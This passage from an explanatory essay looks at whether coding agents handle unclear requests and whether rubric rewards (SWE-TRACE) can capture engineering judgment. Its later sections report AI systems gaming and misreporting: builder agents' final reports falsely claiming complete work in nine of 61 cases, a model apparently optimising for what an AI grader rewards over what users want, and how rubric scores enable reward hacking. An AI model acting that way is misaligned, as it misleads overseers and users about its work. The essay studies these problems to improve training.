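These scores don't measure how well builders handle unclear requests, because the written requirement states everything the hidden cases test. The builders had to follow instructions that no example covered, and they often failed even with feedback. In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten Editing runs, the finished agent still violated a requirement named in the feedback.

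Agent errors and timeouts also explain much of the Creation result. Wang and colleagues traced 270 runs on hidden cases and found that 58% failed outright, nearly all for one of these two reasons. The scores are also noisy. GPT-5.6 Sol's three builds of one Editing task scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. The study didn't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, so newer builders may do much better.

### Does checkability explain where agents succeed?

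If training on checkable tasks made models good mainly at checkable work, they should succeed more often at workplace tasks that are easier to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finished, without human help, the work that the company's researchers gave them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate from August 1 to October 18 was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

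TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives OpenAI's rates for communication, analysis and research infrastructure, and the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives those for technical questions and training environments. The last column below is a rough classification, not OpenAI's.

| Work | Estimated success | Could a program check most of it? |
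|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Partly |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Rarely |
| Communication | 69% | Rarely |
| Analysis | 58% | Partly |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | Mostly |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | Partly |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% | Mostly |

How easily a program can check the work doesn't explain this order. Work on new serving code has the lowest rate, even though a program can measure the code's speed and compare its output with that of a slower, trusted version. Communication, which has no such test, has a much higher rate.

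Checkability may still matter despite these figures. Serving code may involve longer jobs with more parts that have to work together. The estimates could also be too generous for communication, because a reader may not notice an error in a summary, while a fault in serving code can stop the system. TechRadar reports that work that seems complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. A fairer comparison would use tasks that take a person equally long and have independent experts grade all of them.

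In interviews for the study, OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Both complaints fit the worry about work with unclear requirements.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam argues more broadly from the same data that benchmarks favor tidy tasks because they need answers that a program can score. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, he calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks put that task length at about nine hours, 33 times as long.

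Part of that gap comes from how people measure task length. Naam notes that the benchmark times are for a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the particular field might work up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a threefold gap. Unclear wording alone probably doesn't account for the rest, because Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests changed his conclusions little.

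### Early reports on GPT-6.2 Astra

User reports describe OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as much better at solving problems than at working out what people want. The newsletter thezvi collected these anecdotes soon after the release from people who chose to comment. The newsletter's author finds the model extremely capable on hard problems but poor at inferring what the user meant, and says it often takes on more than the user asked for. Every, a company that tried the model before its release, complained instead that it stopped too soon when coding a complete product.

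Other users liked it. One said it finished a math project after two months of work with Claude Opus 5.5, and another used it for everything except open-ended design.

One result in the same newsletter points the other way. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of the GDPx benchmark, compared with 9.3% for the previous best model. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. But a model could be good at asking permission and bad at asking what someone wants. None of these reports can show which part of Astra's training was responsible for these results.

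### From written criteria to a reward

A rubric reward gives a model credit for qualities that tests miss. Someone first writes a list of criteria for the task and gives each a weight. A judge, usually another language model, then scores the rollout on each criterion from 0 to 1. The reward is the weighted sum

s = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_K q_K

where w is a criterion's weight, q is its score, and the K weights add up to 1. For the export request, the criteria might be that a new phone can restore every note (weight 0.5), that users can easily find the feature (0.3) and that the code reuses the app's existing functions (0.2). If the judge gives these 1, 0.5 and 0, the reward is 0.65.

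*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that RLVR is a special case of rubric rewards, with a single criterion that a program can check. A rubric can therefore include both tests and matters of judgment. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study that used checkable rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either kind of reward alone.

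Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, applied the idea to repairing code in repositories. For each issue, a language model writes criteria about how an agent should go about the repair, such as which functions it should change, whether it avoids pointless repeated checks and how many steps it should take. A judge model compares pairs of rollouts under these criteria. Han and colleagues use its choices, along with pairs in which only one rollout passed the tests, to train a separate reward model that gives each complete rollout a score s. The final reward is

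R = (1 − γ)s if the tests fail

R = γ + (1 − γ)s if the tests pass

with γ between 0.5 and 1. If γ is 0.8, failed rollouts get between 0 and 0.2, and successful ones get between 0.8 and 1. However much the reward model likes a failed rollout, it can't outrank one that passed.

Han and colleagues compared this reward with a reward from tests alone, starting from the same fine-tuned models. The table shows success rates on SWE-bench Verified:

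| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Tests only | Tests and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 37.8% | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| 30 billion parameters | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.5% |

Compared with the tests-only reward, the rubric added 2.7 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger one, and both used about 10% fewer tokens per issue. The smaller model gained only 1.1 points over its starting point, and the rest of its advantage comes from the decline under the tests-only reward. The benchmark has 500 issues, so each advantage amounts to about a dozen issues, and chance could explain either one alone.

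This is evidence that written criteria can help a model learn to pass tests. Han and colleagues measured success with tests and didn't have maintainers review the patches, so their result isn't evidence that the criteria improve what tests miss. The criteria also mostly concern how the model arrives at a repair, and none of them explains how to interpret a vague request.

### Learning to please the judge

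A model trained on a judge's scores may learn to produce what the judge scores highly instead of what the criteria were meant to capture. The gap between passing and failing rewards in *SWE-TRACE* only partly prevents this form of reward hacking.

When every rollout in a group fails, each reward is (1 − γ)s. GRPO divides advantages by the spread of rewards within the group, so the factor 1 − γ cancels. A failed rollout that scores 0.52 when the other seven score 0.50 therefore gets as large an advantage as if it had been the only one to pass. The same thing happens when every rollout passes. The model would learn nothing from such groups under a pass/fail reward, but here the rubric score alone determines what it learns from them.

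A judge that only reads code may be a poor guide to whether the code works. Wang and colleagues ran the agents built in the Creation tasks and also had the same judge model rate the agents' source code on eight dimensions of quality. Excluding agents made by the weakest builder, those that scored zero on the hidden cases averaged 44.2 for code quality, and the rest averaged 45.8. A reward based on these ratings would barely have distinguished working agents from ones that didn't work.

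Judges that trust an agent's own account can also be misled. Wang and colleagues compared the builders' final reports in the Creation and Optimization tasks with records of the builders' actions. Nine of the 61 reports claimed something the records contradicted, and all nine said the work was complete. If such claims raise a judge's scores, training on those scores will make them more common. That is a good reason to show the judge the results of running the program, as Wang and colleagues did for their main scores.

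According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is another anecdote, but trainers could test for the problem directly by having maintainers review patches blind at regular intervals during training. If the grader's scores kept rising while the maintainers' approval stayed flat, the model would be learning to satisfy the grader rather than the maintainers.

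### Can rewards cover engineering judgment?

Optimists can point out that developers already explain much of their judgment to each other in style guides and review comments. FrontierCode's maintainers turned their standards into criteria that a program or a model can apply, and in *SWE-TRACE* a language model wrote the criteria. A rule against copying an existing function applies to every task in a project, so it only has to be written once. Trainers also already know how to build rewards that could address two of the failures described above. Rewarding results on hidden test cases would discourage models from fitting the visible ones, and training with simulated users would give models a reason to ask clarifying questions.

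Skeptics reply that writing the criteria is most of the work. In the export example, the criterion that a new phone can restore every note already settles what the request left open. A model that writes criteria from the same vague request has no more information about what the user wants than the model that writes the program. The criteria-writing model in *SWE-TRACE* had more information because it was also given the tests.

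Good criteria also take a lot of expert time. Cognition's developers spent over 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. At that rate, building a training set the size of Mehta and colleagues', which has 1,700 tasks, would take 68,000 hours, or about 34 years of full-time work for one person. Agents can't yet do most of this work unaided, if OpenAI's 29% success rate for building training and evaluation environments is a fair guide.

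Each side is probably right about a different kind of judgment. A project's code and past reviews reflect its conventions, so a model could learn to turn those conventions into criteria. What a particular customer wants from an export button may not be written down anywhere. Training can teach a model to notice that this information is missing and ask for it, but the answer still has to come from the customer.

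A direct comparison would show how much of the criteria-writing models can take over. Maintainers and a model would each write criteria for the same requests, with access to the same repository, and a judge would rank the same patches separately under each set. If the two rankings were about the same, trainers could use models to produce rubric rewards for that kind of work at low cost. Disagreements would show where trainers still need a person to specify what is wanted.
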